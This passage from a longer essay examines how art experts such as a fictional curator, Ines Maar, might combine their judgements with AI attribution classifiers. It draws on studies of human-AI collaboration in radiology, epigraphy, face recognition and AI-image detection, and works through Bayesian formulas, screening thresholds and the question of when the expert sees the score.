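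The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. One shadow on a lung can raise both estimates, and a radiologist who treats them as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. Double counting can make a reader less accurate, whereas giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself, because she still moves in the right direction. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The AI made them less accurate when it was uncertain and more accurate when it was confident that disease was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If connoisseurs make the same mistakes, scores near the threshold will do the most harm.

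People can also under-rely on an algorithm because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI fact-checker. These participants also adjusted their judgments too little in response to the AI, almost entirely because they trusted their own information too much. They gave the AI's information about the right weight. The remedy depends on the cause. If Maar underrates the classifier, its error rates on studio pictures may persuade her to rely on it more. If she overrates herself, she needs to see the results of her own blind trial.

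### When discounting is right

An expert who has information the classifier lacks may be right to keep her opinion. To see how much a classifier's result should change her opinion, suppose that Maar and a simpler classifier both assess her panel from the same photograph, and that the master and his studio are equally likely to have painted it. The classifier correctly attributes 80 of every 100 pictures by the master, Maar correctly attributes 70, and each is just as accurate on the studio's pictures. How often both are wrong about the same picture depends on how similarly they assess pictures.

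| Out of 100 pictures | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 |
| Only the classifier right | 24 | 16 |
| Only Maar right | 14 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 |

Maar attributes the panel to the studio and the classifier attributes it to the master, so exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that the master painted it is 24/(24 + 14), or 63 per cent. If their mistakes overlap, it is 16/(16 + 6), or 73 per cent. Overlap therefore gives Maar more reason to move towards the answer of a more accurate classifier when they disagree, because her opinion adds little to the score. Overlap also makes agreement weaker evidence. If both had chosen the master, the probability would be 82 per cent instead of 90.

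Now suppose Maar has also found a record in the studio's accounts of paying an assistant for a panel of this subject and size. Such a record is, say, 20 times more probable if the studio painted the panel. The table shows how the score should change her estimate when her mistakes and the algorithm's overlap.

| Maar's evidence | Probability of the master before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
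| The photograph | 30% | 73% |
| The photograph and the account book | 2% | 12% |

The score multiplies the odds by about 6.2 in both rows. With the account book, Maar's estimate changes by only ten percentage points because she started with much stronger evidence, and she is right to keep the attribution "studio of".

People tend to give an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have useful information that it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found this when they asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. Showing them which information the algorithm used cut errors by 25 per cent, and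 getting them to depart from its prediction only because of information it lacked cut errors by 34 per cent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar approach, which is to ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have.

Maar may discount a score if she can name evidence the classifier did not have and explain why it is more probable under her attribution than under the rival one. The payment to the assistant meets this test, but a tree-ring date within the master's lifetime does not, because his studio was using the same wood. Her viewing of the original painting counts only for what the photograph left out, such as the relief of the paint. She may also discount a score if the photograph is poor or the developers never tested the classifier on this kind of picture, as long as she would raise the same objection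 to a score she liked.

The test undervalues experts who can recognise an artist's hand but can't say how. A blind trial can show whether they have this ability. If Maar does better than the classifier on pictures of this kind, her opinion deserves more weight even when she can't explain it.

### The reasons connoisseurs give

Bendor Grosvenor, an art historian who has identified several lost Old Masters, set out his doubts in the Financial Times in November 2025. The art historian Noah Charney writes in *Patterns without desires* that Grosvenor thinks artists experiment, collaborate and break their own habits, so a program trained on an artist's typical works might fail on the exceptional ones.

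Some evidence supports this objection for low scores. The networks that Ugail and colleagues trained on drawings rejected more genuine works than expected, and Rubens's *Head of a Young Man* scored low on a classifier trained on few studies of heads. But the objection is no reason to dismiss a low score for an ordinary picture, and it doesn't explain why a doubtful picture would score high. Connoisseurs can also fail on exceptional works, as the Rembrandt Research Project did with *The Polish Rider*. Developers could measure the problem by training a classifier without any head studies and then using it to score them.

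Clovis Whitfield, an art historian and dealer, replied in the same newspaper that algorithms learn from connoisseurs' accumulated judgements and add scale and consistency. In Whitfield's view, the algorithms produce probabilities, which scholars may accept or reject like any other evidence. This answers the fear that programs will replace experts, but not the worry that they will repeat experts' mistakes. Charney considers that worry misplaced because the analysis takes no account of a picture's prestige or price. However, ignoring prestige and price does not correct a wrong attribution in the training data. Elgammal and Finnefrock, who develop such methods themselves, concede in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems* (2021) that an AI built to imitate human judgement may repeat connoisseurs' mistakes.

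A second objection is that nobody can digitise an intimate knowledge of one artist. *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (Kallir, 2026) describes how a specialist learns an artist's materials, the phases of his style, his collectors and their stamps, and how these fit together in genuine works. An AI has only photographs, and Kallir writes that training it properly can take thousands of them, while few artists left that many works.

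Much of this meets the test for discounting a score, since a photograph of the front of a drawing may not show the kind of paper or a stamp on the back. But Kallir also says that she and her staff can easily recognise most of the fakes they receive. Those are probably the easiest for a classifier too, as amateur imitations of Pollock were, so a useful comparison would test experts and classifiers on the harder cases. The figure of thousands is too high a minimum, because Ugail and colleagues used 20 drawings per artist, though their error rates show that accuracy suffers with so few examples.

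Small oeuvres limit experts too. Fewer than 40 Vermeers survive, and Charney recounts that in 2022 the National Gallery of Art in Washington decided that its *Girl with a Flute* was not by Vermeer, while the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam disagreed. Kallir adds that art is inherently subjective, so AI offers only an illusion of certainty. But whether Schiele made a drawing is a matter of fact, even if its quality may be subjective. Carina Popovici, the founder of Art Recognition, replies to such defences of expertise by pointing to the Beltracchi forgeries, which fooled leading scholars, though this doesn't show that an algorithm would have done better.

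Nils Büttner raises the third objection, that a comparison is only as good as its reference works. In his CODART essay, he notes that one company considers about 200 images enough, although Rubens left some 1,800 painted compositions and 800 oil sketches. The proportion matters less than he implies, because 200 pictures that cover Rubens's formats, periods and subjects could be more useful than a thousand large altarpieces. Büttner's stronger point is that Rubens used a streaky underlayer on panel and an opaque grey one on canvas, and the two look different in photographs. Developers can check whether this difference matters by reporting errors for panels and canvases separately.

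Weak reference works are no reason to prefer the connoisseur, who depends on them too. Developers reply that they choose theirs carefully. Charney says that reputable firms start from the catalogue raisonné and add known forgeries and derivative works. Büttner has since worked with Art Recognition on a training set for van Dyck. His choices may well have improved it, but any later agreement between him and that classifier will be weaker evidence for an attribution.

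### What each side stands to gain

Most of the people in this argument have a stake in it. Kallir, a former dealer, has issued opinions on Schiele since 1990 and heads an institute that receives submissions. Popovici's company sells the analyses she defends. Charney discloses that he helped write the framework for responsible use that Art Recognition and the Center for Art Law published. In 2023 Büttner wrote that AI would be useful and impartial only if its programmers had no financial interest. By August 2024 he had published joint work with a company that sells AI.

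Experts and companies both have interests that don't make their arguments wrong but suggest where to check them. Experts have a reason to look for faults in a tool that might replace them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, though this compares two separate studies. Companies have a reason to sound certain. Elgammal and Finnefrock were surprised that one firm gave an "oddly precise" figure of 91.78 per cent against an attribution to Rubens without a detailed peer-reviewed account of its method. They have an interest too, since Finnefrock is an executive of a firm that analyses art scientifically.

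### Which mistake to expect

Over-reliance and under-reliance can come from the same habit. Someone who always moves a third of the way towards a score will move too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. When a case is close, even a small move is enough to change the answer. This may partly explain why the radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight, while those reading mammograms often followed wrong suggestions.

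Confidence makes under-reliance more likely, and people are more confident when a task seems easy. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and held others to stricter rules. Those with the easy target were more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67) and less likely to choose the model, although they trusted it about as much as the others. Maar is therefore more likely to dismiss a sound score for the master she has studied for twenty years than for a sketch from a school she hardly knows. With difficult pictures, the risk shifts towards over-reliance, as it did for the pathologists who followed wrong suggestions on hard cases. But confidence does not fully protect experts from being misled by a model. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without it, they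 were confident that disease was absent.

An expert is more likely to reject the tool when she notices its mistakes, but she keeps trusting it when she can't see them, as may have happened in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The order of the results could matter too. Maar may never take the classifier seriously again if its first result is an absurd score for a famous altarpiece, and she may stop checking its results if the first ten are right, as they were in the mammography experiment.

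The effect of a score's direction is less clear, because the experiments with Greek teachers and mammography readers suggest different patterns. For connoisseurs, it may matter more whether the score contradicts something they have published. Charney observes that scholars and institutions dislike changing their minds in public, and that some become entrenched.

High stakes also seem to make people rely too little on algorithms. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert when the decision was especially important. An expensive purchase might therefore make a curator stick to her own opinion, although fear of a lawsuit could make her use the score as cover. If these findings carry over to paintings, a specialist who has published on the picture and has seen the classifier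 make a bad mistake is most likely to disregard a sound score, while a generalist who faces a difficult picture, has no opinion in print and has had a run of good results from the tool is most likely to follow a bad one.

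## Choosing how to combine the two judgements

Before Ines Maar chooses a way to combine her opinion with the classifier's, she needs to know whether combining them is likely to help. An expert may gain nothing from a score if she trusts it too much on some pictures and too little on others. Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an algorithm together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either alone. Synergy is the fairer test for a museum that could use the classifier by itself.

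### Whether combining helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments (2020–2023). It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of individual performances. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

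When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). The pattern appears in two tasks that one team tested with the same experimental design and an AI that was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
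| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing an AI's mistakes. If so, a specialist has more to gain from an algorithm's score than a generalist does, although generalists are more likely to ask for one.

Comparing the combined judgement with that of the better party slightly understates the value of combining, because researchers learn which party was better only after the experiment, whereas a museum has to choose beforehand. If Maar gets 17 of 20 test pictures right and the classifier gets 15, the difference could easily be due to chance. In that case, combining their judgements protects the museum against relying on the wrong one.

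For their October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the figures. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allow the second comparison, because most of the experiments didn't report how the AI did alone and so can't show whether adding a person improved on it.

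Pairs did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer finding is stronger evidence but not proof, since the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The update also covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and leaves out simple predictive models and shallow classifiers. A program that returns one score for a photograph of a painting is more like the mostly non-generative systems in the 2024 review. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any single case. The agents may also have missed or misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

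### Historians and damaged inscriptions

The most relevant successes come from epigraphy, the study of inscriptions. Epigraphers restore missing words and work out where and when a text was carved. Like connoisseurs, they rely largely on comparison with known examples, many of which earlier scholars labelled.

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a model for ancient Greek. The researchers tested its restorations by hiding one to ten letters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answers. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025) describes its successor for Latin, Aeneas, and a test of it with 23 historians. They worked on 60 inscriptions, first unaided and then with either similar inscriptions the model had found or both those and its predictions (Google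 DeepMind, *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past*, 2025). ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* gives the figures for restoration, and The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives those for dating.

| Task | Historians alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring Greek, passages right (Ithaca) | 25% | 62% | 72% |
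| Restoring Latin, character error rate (Aeneas) | 39% | Above 21% | 21% |
| Placing Latin texts (Aeneas) | Less accurate than the pair | Less accurate than the pair | Most accurate |
| Dating Latin texts, average error (Aeneas) | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years |

Historians working with the model did better than either alone at restoring texts and identifying where they came from. Identifying a text's origin is the task closest to attribution, since it means choosing among 62 Roman provinces. Google DeepMind reports that the model alone is 72 per cent accurate at this. The model also greatly improved the historians' dating, but together they did no better than the model alone. Assael and colleagues did not test historians with Ithaca on places or dates.

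Ithaca gave the historians its 20 most likely restorations in order, which helps explain the gain in restoration. The right one was in the list 78 per cent of the time but at the top only 62 per cent, so a historian could beat the model by recognising a better restoration further down. Historians can check each restoration against the grammar and sense of the sentence, but they can't check a date this way, which may be why they could not improve on the model's dating.

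These historians also beat a much stronger model, contrary to the usual pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. Restoration may be an exception because it requires people to produce an answer instead of choosing from a few fixed options, and the review found better results on such tasks. Curators might benefit similarly from a program that lists likely painters, provided they can test each name against evidence the program lacks.

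The historians' unaided results were probably lower than they could have been. Ithaca's evaluators were two graduate students, who completed about 50 restorations in two hours. The Aeneas group ranged from master's students to professors and also worked under time pressure, as Evans (2025) points out in *AI for the ancient world*. They tried each task alone before they received help, so some of their improvement may have come from trying the task a second time. Their confidence rose by 44 per cent, but that isn't evidence of accuracy. Evans warns that restored text can lead unwary readers to unsafe conclusions.

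Paintings also offer a model much less to learn from. Aeneas had more than 176,000 inscriptions, many of them formulaic, while the Rubens classifier had 141 paintings. When the writer Jason Colavito gave Aeneas part of a complete inscription, it identified the style and approximate date but got the names and numbers badly wrong, The Debrief reports. Such a model does best on typical examples, and pictures are often disputed because something about them is atypical.

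A pairing that works with one model may not work with the next. *Stoicheia* (2026) describes a newer model for Greek that restored 415 test passages that Aeneas got wrong, while Aeneas restored only 100 that the newer model got wrong. The historians who improved on Ithaca's results might not improve on this model's. A museum that has tested its curators with one version of a classifier should test them again with each new version.

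### Faces and AI-made pictures

Forensic face examiners, who judge whether photographs show the same person, offer a second comparison. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, used 20 difficult pairs of photographs from a professional test. They measured accuracy by how reliably each participant rated pairs showing the same person above pairs showing different people. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

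| Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as groups | 97.4% |
| Individual forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers, people with a natural gift for faces | 88.0% |
| Neural networks | 87.6% |
| People without special skill | 76.2% |

The individual experts and the networks were about equally accurate but disagreed about which faces looked alike. This is a good reason to combine them, because judges who differ are less likely to make the same mistakes. Towler and colleagues conclude that the most promising method is statistical fusion, in which a formula merges the ratings of different kinds of expert without discussion. The laboratories' result shows that people can also gain a lot from one another, although nobody recorded how the laboratories reached their decisions.

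The choice of expert also matters. In an earlier University of New South Wales study of face comparison (UNSW, 2018), individuals' accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, which is equivalent to guessing, to 100 per cent. A museum that pairs a good classifier with a connoisseur near the bottom of such a range will probably make its attributions worse.

Artists who try to recognise AI-made images do a job more like a connoisseur's. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) compared Hive, a commercial detector, with 13 professional artists experienced in spotting such images. They then combined one artist with Hive, taking the more confident verdict when the two disagreed. They repeated the test on images altered with Glaze, a tool that makes changes people can hardly see but that can mislead a program.

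| Images | Hive alone | One artist alone | More confident verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 83% | 92% |
| Altered with Glaze | 87% | 85% | 93% |

On unaltered images, adding an artist's judgement to Hive's only made the results worse. On altered images, Hive and the artists made different mistakes. Hive classified 20 per cent of the AI images as human work, compared with 7 per cent for the artists. But the artists classified 23 per cent of the human pictures as AI, often because they mistook a human artist's slip for a machine's, compared with 6 per cent for Hive. Together, they came close to the lower of the two error rates for both AI and human pictures. The percentages imply only about 130 judgements of altered images, with 17 mistakes by Hive and ten by the pair, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

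On these figures, the pair would be more accurate overall than Hive only if more than about half of the images had been altered. Adding the artist to the detector therefore makes sense only for someone who expects many attempts at deception.

Adding more detectors helped less. When Ha and colleagues combined Hive with two other programs, accuracy on heavily altered images rose only from 81 to 83 per cent. All three programs had trouble with the same alteration, so combining them could do little to correct their errors. Buying scores from three companies that trained their programs on the same catalogue might likewise be little better than buying a score from one.

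Letting the more confident verdict win is safe only if both parties are well calibrated, because some people are confident when they are wrong. Many of the super-recognisers' errors in Towler and colleagues' test were confident claims that two different people were the same person. The forensic examiners made no errors of that kind, and they called nearly 10 per cent of comparisons inconclusive. In attribution, the rule would favour an over-confident classifier over a cautious connoisseur, or a brash connoisseur over a classifier, regardless of which was more accurate.

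### Leaving the decision to the expert

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. This is also how museums would naturally use a score. In terms of odds, the expert's decision amounts to

final odds = (her own odds)^(1 − *w*) × (the algorithm's odds)^*w*

where *w* is the weight she gives the algorithm, between 0 and 1. Suppose Maar puts the probability that the master painted a picture at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and a calibrated algorithm puts it at 80 per cent, or 4 to 1. With *w* at 0.5 she ends at even odds, and with *w* at 0.25 at odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

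This method lets her change *w* for good reasons, such as a poor photograph or a document that the algorithm never had. But she can also change it for bad reasons without anyone noticing. She may give the score a weight of 0.1 because it contradicts her last book, or 0.9 because she is tired. The method therefore depends on her ability to recognise when she knows better than the algorithm, an ability that people with low accuracy seem to lack.

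### Adding up the evidence

A fixed formula removes that freedom. The usual one works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes simple addition:

log-odds after both = log-odds before + *a* × log(expert's ratio) + *b* × log(algorithm's ratio)

Each ratio is the likelihood ratio of that party's verdict. The weights *a* and *b* are both 1 if the two parties make their mistakes independently.

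If a picture has a 10 per cent prior probability of being the master's, the odds are 1 to 9. In blind trials, Maar has accepted 60 per cent of the master's pictures and 10 per cent of other people's, so her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 6. The classifier has accepted 80 per cent of the master's and 10 per cent of the others', a ratio of 8. Her acceptance alone would raise the probability to 40 per cent, and the classifier's alone to 47 per cent. If both accept the picture and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds become 1/9 × 6 × 8, or 48 to 9, and the probability is 84 per cent.

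But suppose Maar learned from the same catalogue that supplied the classifier's labels, and the catalogue wrongly includes some of the studio's work. Both will then tend to accept the same studio pictures. Counting pictures shows how much damage these correlated errors do. Of 1,000 such pictures, 100 are by the master and 900 by others.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
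| Master's pictures that both accept | 48 | 48 |
| Other people's pictures that both accept | 9 | 36 |
| Probability that the master painted a picture both accept | 84% | 57% |

Maar wrongly accepts 90 of the 900 in both columns. If the mistakes are unrelated, the classifier also accepts 10 per cent of those 90, or nine. In the right-hand column it accepts 40 per cent of the 90, although its error rate over all 900 is still 10 per cent. Among the pictures Maar accepts, the classifier is therefore only twice as likely to accept the master's work as anyone else's (80 per cent against 40). The odds that a picture they both accept is the master's are 1/9 × 6 × 2, or 12 to 9, which gives a probability of 57 per cent. This is the same as keeping *a* at 1 in the formula and lowering *b* to a third.

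Many people would instead average the two opinions. Weighting the two log-odds figures equally gives 43 per cent here, and no average can exceed the higher of the two figures. In the formula, averaging means choosing *a* and *b* that add up to 1. This is reasonable when both parties have weighed the same evidence and differ only through small, random errors. It gives too cautious a figure when each has noticed something the other missed, since two independent pieces of evidence should make her surer than either one alone.

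A buyer cannot work out from two separate error rates how often the connoisseur and the algorithm are wrong about the same picture. Both have to judge the same test pictures, and somebody has to count the mistakes they share. The labels for that test must also come from outside the catalogue, or the 36 shared mistakes may be counted as correct answers.

Ithaca, for example, avoided a mistake in its experts' labels. Many historians had dated a group of Athenian decrees to before 446 BC because the inscriptions used an old form of the letter sigma, with three strokes instead of four. In 1990, laser scanning confirmed that one inscription with the old letter dated from 418 BC, and scholars later redated others. The standard database still had the early dates. Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees, trained Ithaca on the rest and then used it to date the decrees it hadn't seen. Its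 dates differed from the new ones by an average of five years, compared with 27 for the database's.

Removing the disputed labels was essential, but it probably also helped that Ithaca reads transcribed text, which does not show the letter shape that had misled the historians. A classifier is most useful as a second opinion when it uses evidence that the connoisseur does not. To avoid testing a classifier on labels it has learned from, developers could train several versions, each without a different part of the catalogue. *Stoicheia* did this with ten versions, so there is always one that can examine a given document without having trained on it.

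### Screening and referral

An algorithm can also decide which pictures an expert needs to see. This suits institutions that receive far more enquiries than they can examine, as long as they never accept a picture on its score alone. The expert should then examine a picture whenever

probability that it is genuine > cost of an examination / cost of missing a genuine work

If missing a genuine work costs 100 times as much as an examination, the connoisseur should examine every work that has a probability of being genuine above 1 per cent.

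Suppose a museum receives 1,000 enquiries, of which ten concern genuine works. It sets the classifier's threshold low, so that 95 per cent of genuine works and 20 per cent of the others pass. On average, 9.5 genuine works and 198 others reach the expert, and the museum turns away the remaining 792 or so without an examination. The expert's workload falls by almost four-fifths, but the museum misses an average of one original in every 2,000 enquiries. By the rule above, this is worthwhile if missing an original is less bad than having to carry out about 1,600 more examinations. A museum looking for a lost Van Gogh may well consider missing it worse than that.

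Referral also changes the expert's starting point. About 4.6 per cent of the pictures that reach her are genuine, compared with 1 per cent of all enquiries. If she takes 4.6 per cent as her prior, she must not count the classifier's acceptance again.

The museum should send the expert the pictures with middling scores, along with any picture that has a poor photograph, an unusual format or technique, or a promising document, whatever its score. Classifiers can be badly wrong even when their scores are very high or very low. The Pollock classifier gave 0.95 to a picture by Henri Michaux, and a low score may just mean that the training set contained nothing like the picture.

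Checking a few rejected pictures afterwards is almost useless here, because only about one in 32 random samples of 50 would contain a missed original. The museum will learn more by adding photographs of securely documented works to the enquiries and counting how many the classifier rejects. These works should not have been in the classifier's training data, and they should include unusual ones, which it is most likely to reject.

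### Dividing the question

The three methods so far ask both parties who painted the picture. A museum can instead break the question up and give each part to whoever has the better evidence for it. For a workshop picture, the natural division is

P(master) = P(made in his workshop) × P(master painted it, if made there)

Connoisseurs and laboratory analysts can determine whether a painting came from the master's workshop using the panel, the preparation layers, the account books and the composition, none of which the classifier uses properly. A classifier trained only on paintings by the master and his assistants can then help determine which of them painted it, where laboratory tests are weak.

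Suppose Maar is 90 per cent sure that a panel came from the workshop, and thinks that, if it did, the master and an assistant are equally likely to have painted it. The classifier accepts the panel, with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for the master against his assistants. That raises the probability that the master painted it, if it came from the workshop, from 50 to 76 per cent. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 68 per cent for the master, 22 for an assistant and 10 for somebody outside the workshop. These three probabilities have the same form as the grades in a catalogue, unlike a single percentage for or against the master.

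Dividing the work also makes correlated errors less likely, because the two parties no longer judge the same features. But a classifier trained only on workshop painters will return a meaningless score for a nineteenth-century copy, so a mistake on the first question invalidates the answer to the second. The developers also need enough documented pictures by assistants, and for many workshops these don't exist.

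Other ways of dividing the work need less data. An algorithm can search thousands of photographs for similar compositions, much as Aeneas finds similar inscriptions, and the connoisseur can decide what the similarities mean. It can also compare many small areas of paint while she assesses the painting's condition and later restoration. She might then tell the developers which areas to leave out, because a restorer's brushwork isn't evidence of how the master painted.

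### Fixed rules and the data they need

Psychologists have long argued for using a formula in the final step. They call the question clinical versus statistical prediction, because much of the early work was about clinicians predicting their patients' outcomes. Their main evidence is the review of 136 studies in which formulas did better than people on average. A formula always gives the same evidence the same weight, whereas a person's weighting shifts with mood, recent cases and the order in which they see the evidence.

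The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the same view. A statistical combination would have beaten most of the radiologists, while those who combined the two judgements themselves gained nothing on average. This suggests that a museum should collect Maar's opinion and the algorithm's score separately, then combine them with a formula it has chosen beforehand.

But such formulas have to be fitted to known outcomes. A university eventually finds out which students did well, and a hospital finds out which patients recovered, but museums rarely find out who painted a picture. In the example above, the added ratio of 2 depends on the classifier accepting 40 per cent of the pictures that Maar wrongly accepted. If a blind trial included 100 pictures by other painters, she would wrongly accept about ten of them, and the classifier would accept perhaps four of those ten. The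 true share could then be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, which would put the final probability anywhere from 81 down to 42 per cent. Few artists have assistants and imitators with 100 documented pictures between them, so most museums would have even less data.

This is a strong reason to doubt a formula's exact result, but a weaker reason to avoid using a formula. An expert who combines the evidence in her head needs the same missing information, and she guesses at it without writing the guess down. Maar can keep *a* at 1 and try every value of *b* from 0, where the classifier adds nothing, to 1, where its mistakes are independent of hers. The probability rises from 40 to 84 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent once *b* exceeds about 0.2. She can therefore conclude that the master is more likely than not if she believes that the classifier adds a little, but to conclude that he is very likely,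 she has to believe that its mistakes are almost independent of hers, which is hard to defend if they learned from the same catalogue.

A formula also can't account for one-off evidence, such as a letter in which an assistant complains about painting the panel. Maar should be free to override the result when she has evidence like this. If she overrides it often, the museum is no longer relying on the formula, and it should compare her overrides with the formula's results in cases where the painter is later established.

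### Which method for which picture

The choice depends mainly on how many pictures there are, whether the classifier has passed a test on the other plausible artists, and what evidence only the expert has.

| Attribution problem | Method to prefer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of enquiries, nearly all of them hopeless | The algorithm screens and the expert examines the rest | A measured rate of false rejections, including for unusual works |
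| An unknown painter with many candidates | The algorithm proposes a list and the expert chooses | Enough works by every serious candidate |
| A workshop picture, perhaps by several hands | Each party answers a separate question | A classifier tested on the assistants |
| A long series of similar works, such as an artist's drawings | A fixed formula adds up the evidence | A blind trial of both parties on the same works |
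| One disputed picture with unusual documents | The expert decides, with the score as advice | Evidence she can name and the classifier lacked |
| One party clearly more accurate on this kind of picture, with nothing for the other to add | That party alone | A test large enough to show the difference |

*Old Woman with a Candle* belongs with the workshop pictures. Maar and the laboratory can establish whether it came from the Antwerp studio, and the classifier's score can then help decide whether the master or an assistant painted it. But Maar hardly knows the school of the landscape sketch that the dealer showed her, so her opinion may add nothing to the classifier's 0.21 and could make the result worse. The museum would do better to combine the score with the opinion of a specialist in that school.

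## Deciding when the expert sees the score and what comes with it

Any formula that adds Ines Maar's evidence to the classifier's must use the opinion she held before she knew the score, or it will count part of the score twice. The museum therefore has to decide when to show her the score and what to show with it. Many companies supply a heat map, and some tools return comparable pictures and documents instead of a score.

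### Score first, alongside or last

Maar could read the company's report before she looks at the panel, keep the score beside her while she looks, or write down her own judgement before opening the report. Nobody appears to have compared these options in a study of connoisseurs, but researchers have tested the order with other people.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants accused of various crimes. Participants saw an assessment from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own. Wrong AI assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before giving their own.

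Experts who answer first may also resist good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings from the start, and others only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling when to rely on it.

Whether answering first helps depends on the algorithm. The imaginary Curator B, who followed nearly every score, got 76 of 100 pictures right with one algorithm and about 57 with a worse one. If answering first made her follow a quarter fewer scores of both kinds, she would average 74.5 with the better algorithm and 60 with the worse one.

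The stronger reason for the expert to write down her opinion before seeing the score is that this leaves a record of how much the score changed it. Accuracy alone does not determine which should come first.

Requiring people to give their own answer first is one of several ways to make them think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 online participants to swap ingredients in meals to cut the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a museum should not choose a procedure by asking curators which one they like.

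Doing more research after seeing an answer is a poor substitute for forming an opinion first. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking answers from a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one experiment, participants read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, and giving half of them guidance from the model on what to check did not help overall. A likely cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A curator who goes to the archive knowing that the classifier's score favours the master may likewise notice the documents that support that attribution and skim the rest.

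That experiment had no group that researched the question before reading the answer, so it can't show that researching first works better. The participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, and GPT-4 is much weaker than current models.

Recchia and colleagues tried a different remedy with 192 people and questions that the model answered correctly three-quarters of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. Maar could similarly write the best case for the master and the best case for an assistant before she opens the report. This would take her an hour and is most likely to help if the score is wrong.

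The case for answering first is weaker for the landscape sketch, because Maar hardly knows the school and her first opinion may be little better than a guess. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and unaided people. They think part of that success may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the others. Maar can follow the same rule if she writes down her answer and how sure she is before she sees the score, since the score could change her confidence. The rule will help less as the algorithms improve, because there will be fewer pictures on which her knowledge adds anything to the score.

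Using the scores first still makes sense when an algorithm screens hundreds of enquiries, since the museum has to act on them before an expert looks at any pictures. But the expert who then examines the remaining pictures needs to know only that they passed, not whether one scored 0.55 and another 0.95.

### Keeping the score sealed

Forensic scientists have a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and colleagues set out in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged, and an examiner who has just studied a suspect's clear print may start to see its details in the smudge. Under the procedure, she analyses the smudged mark and documents her findings before she receives the suspect's print. She may change her analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and the file must show the change. The procedure is called "linear"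 because she reasons from the evidence to the suspect, not the reverse.

In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the idea to decisions that don't involve a suspect's sample. They recommend ordering information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner.

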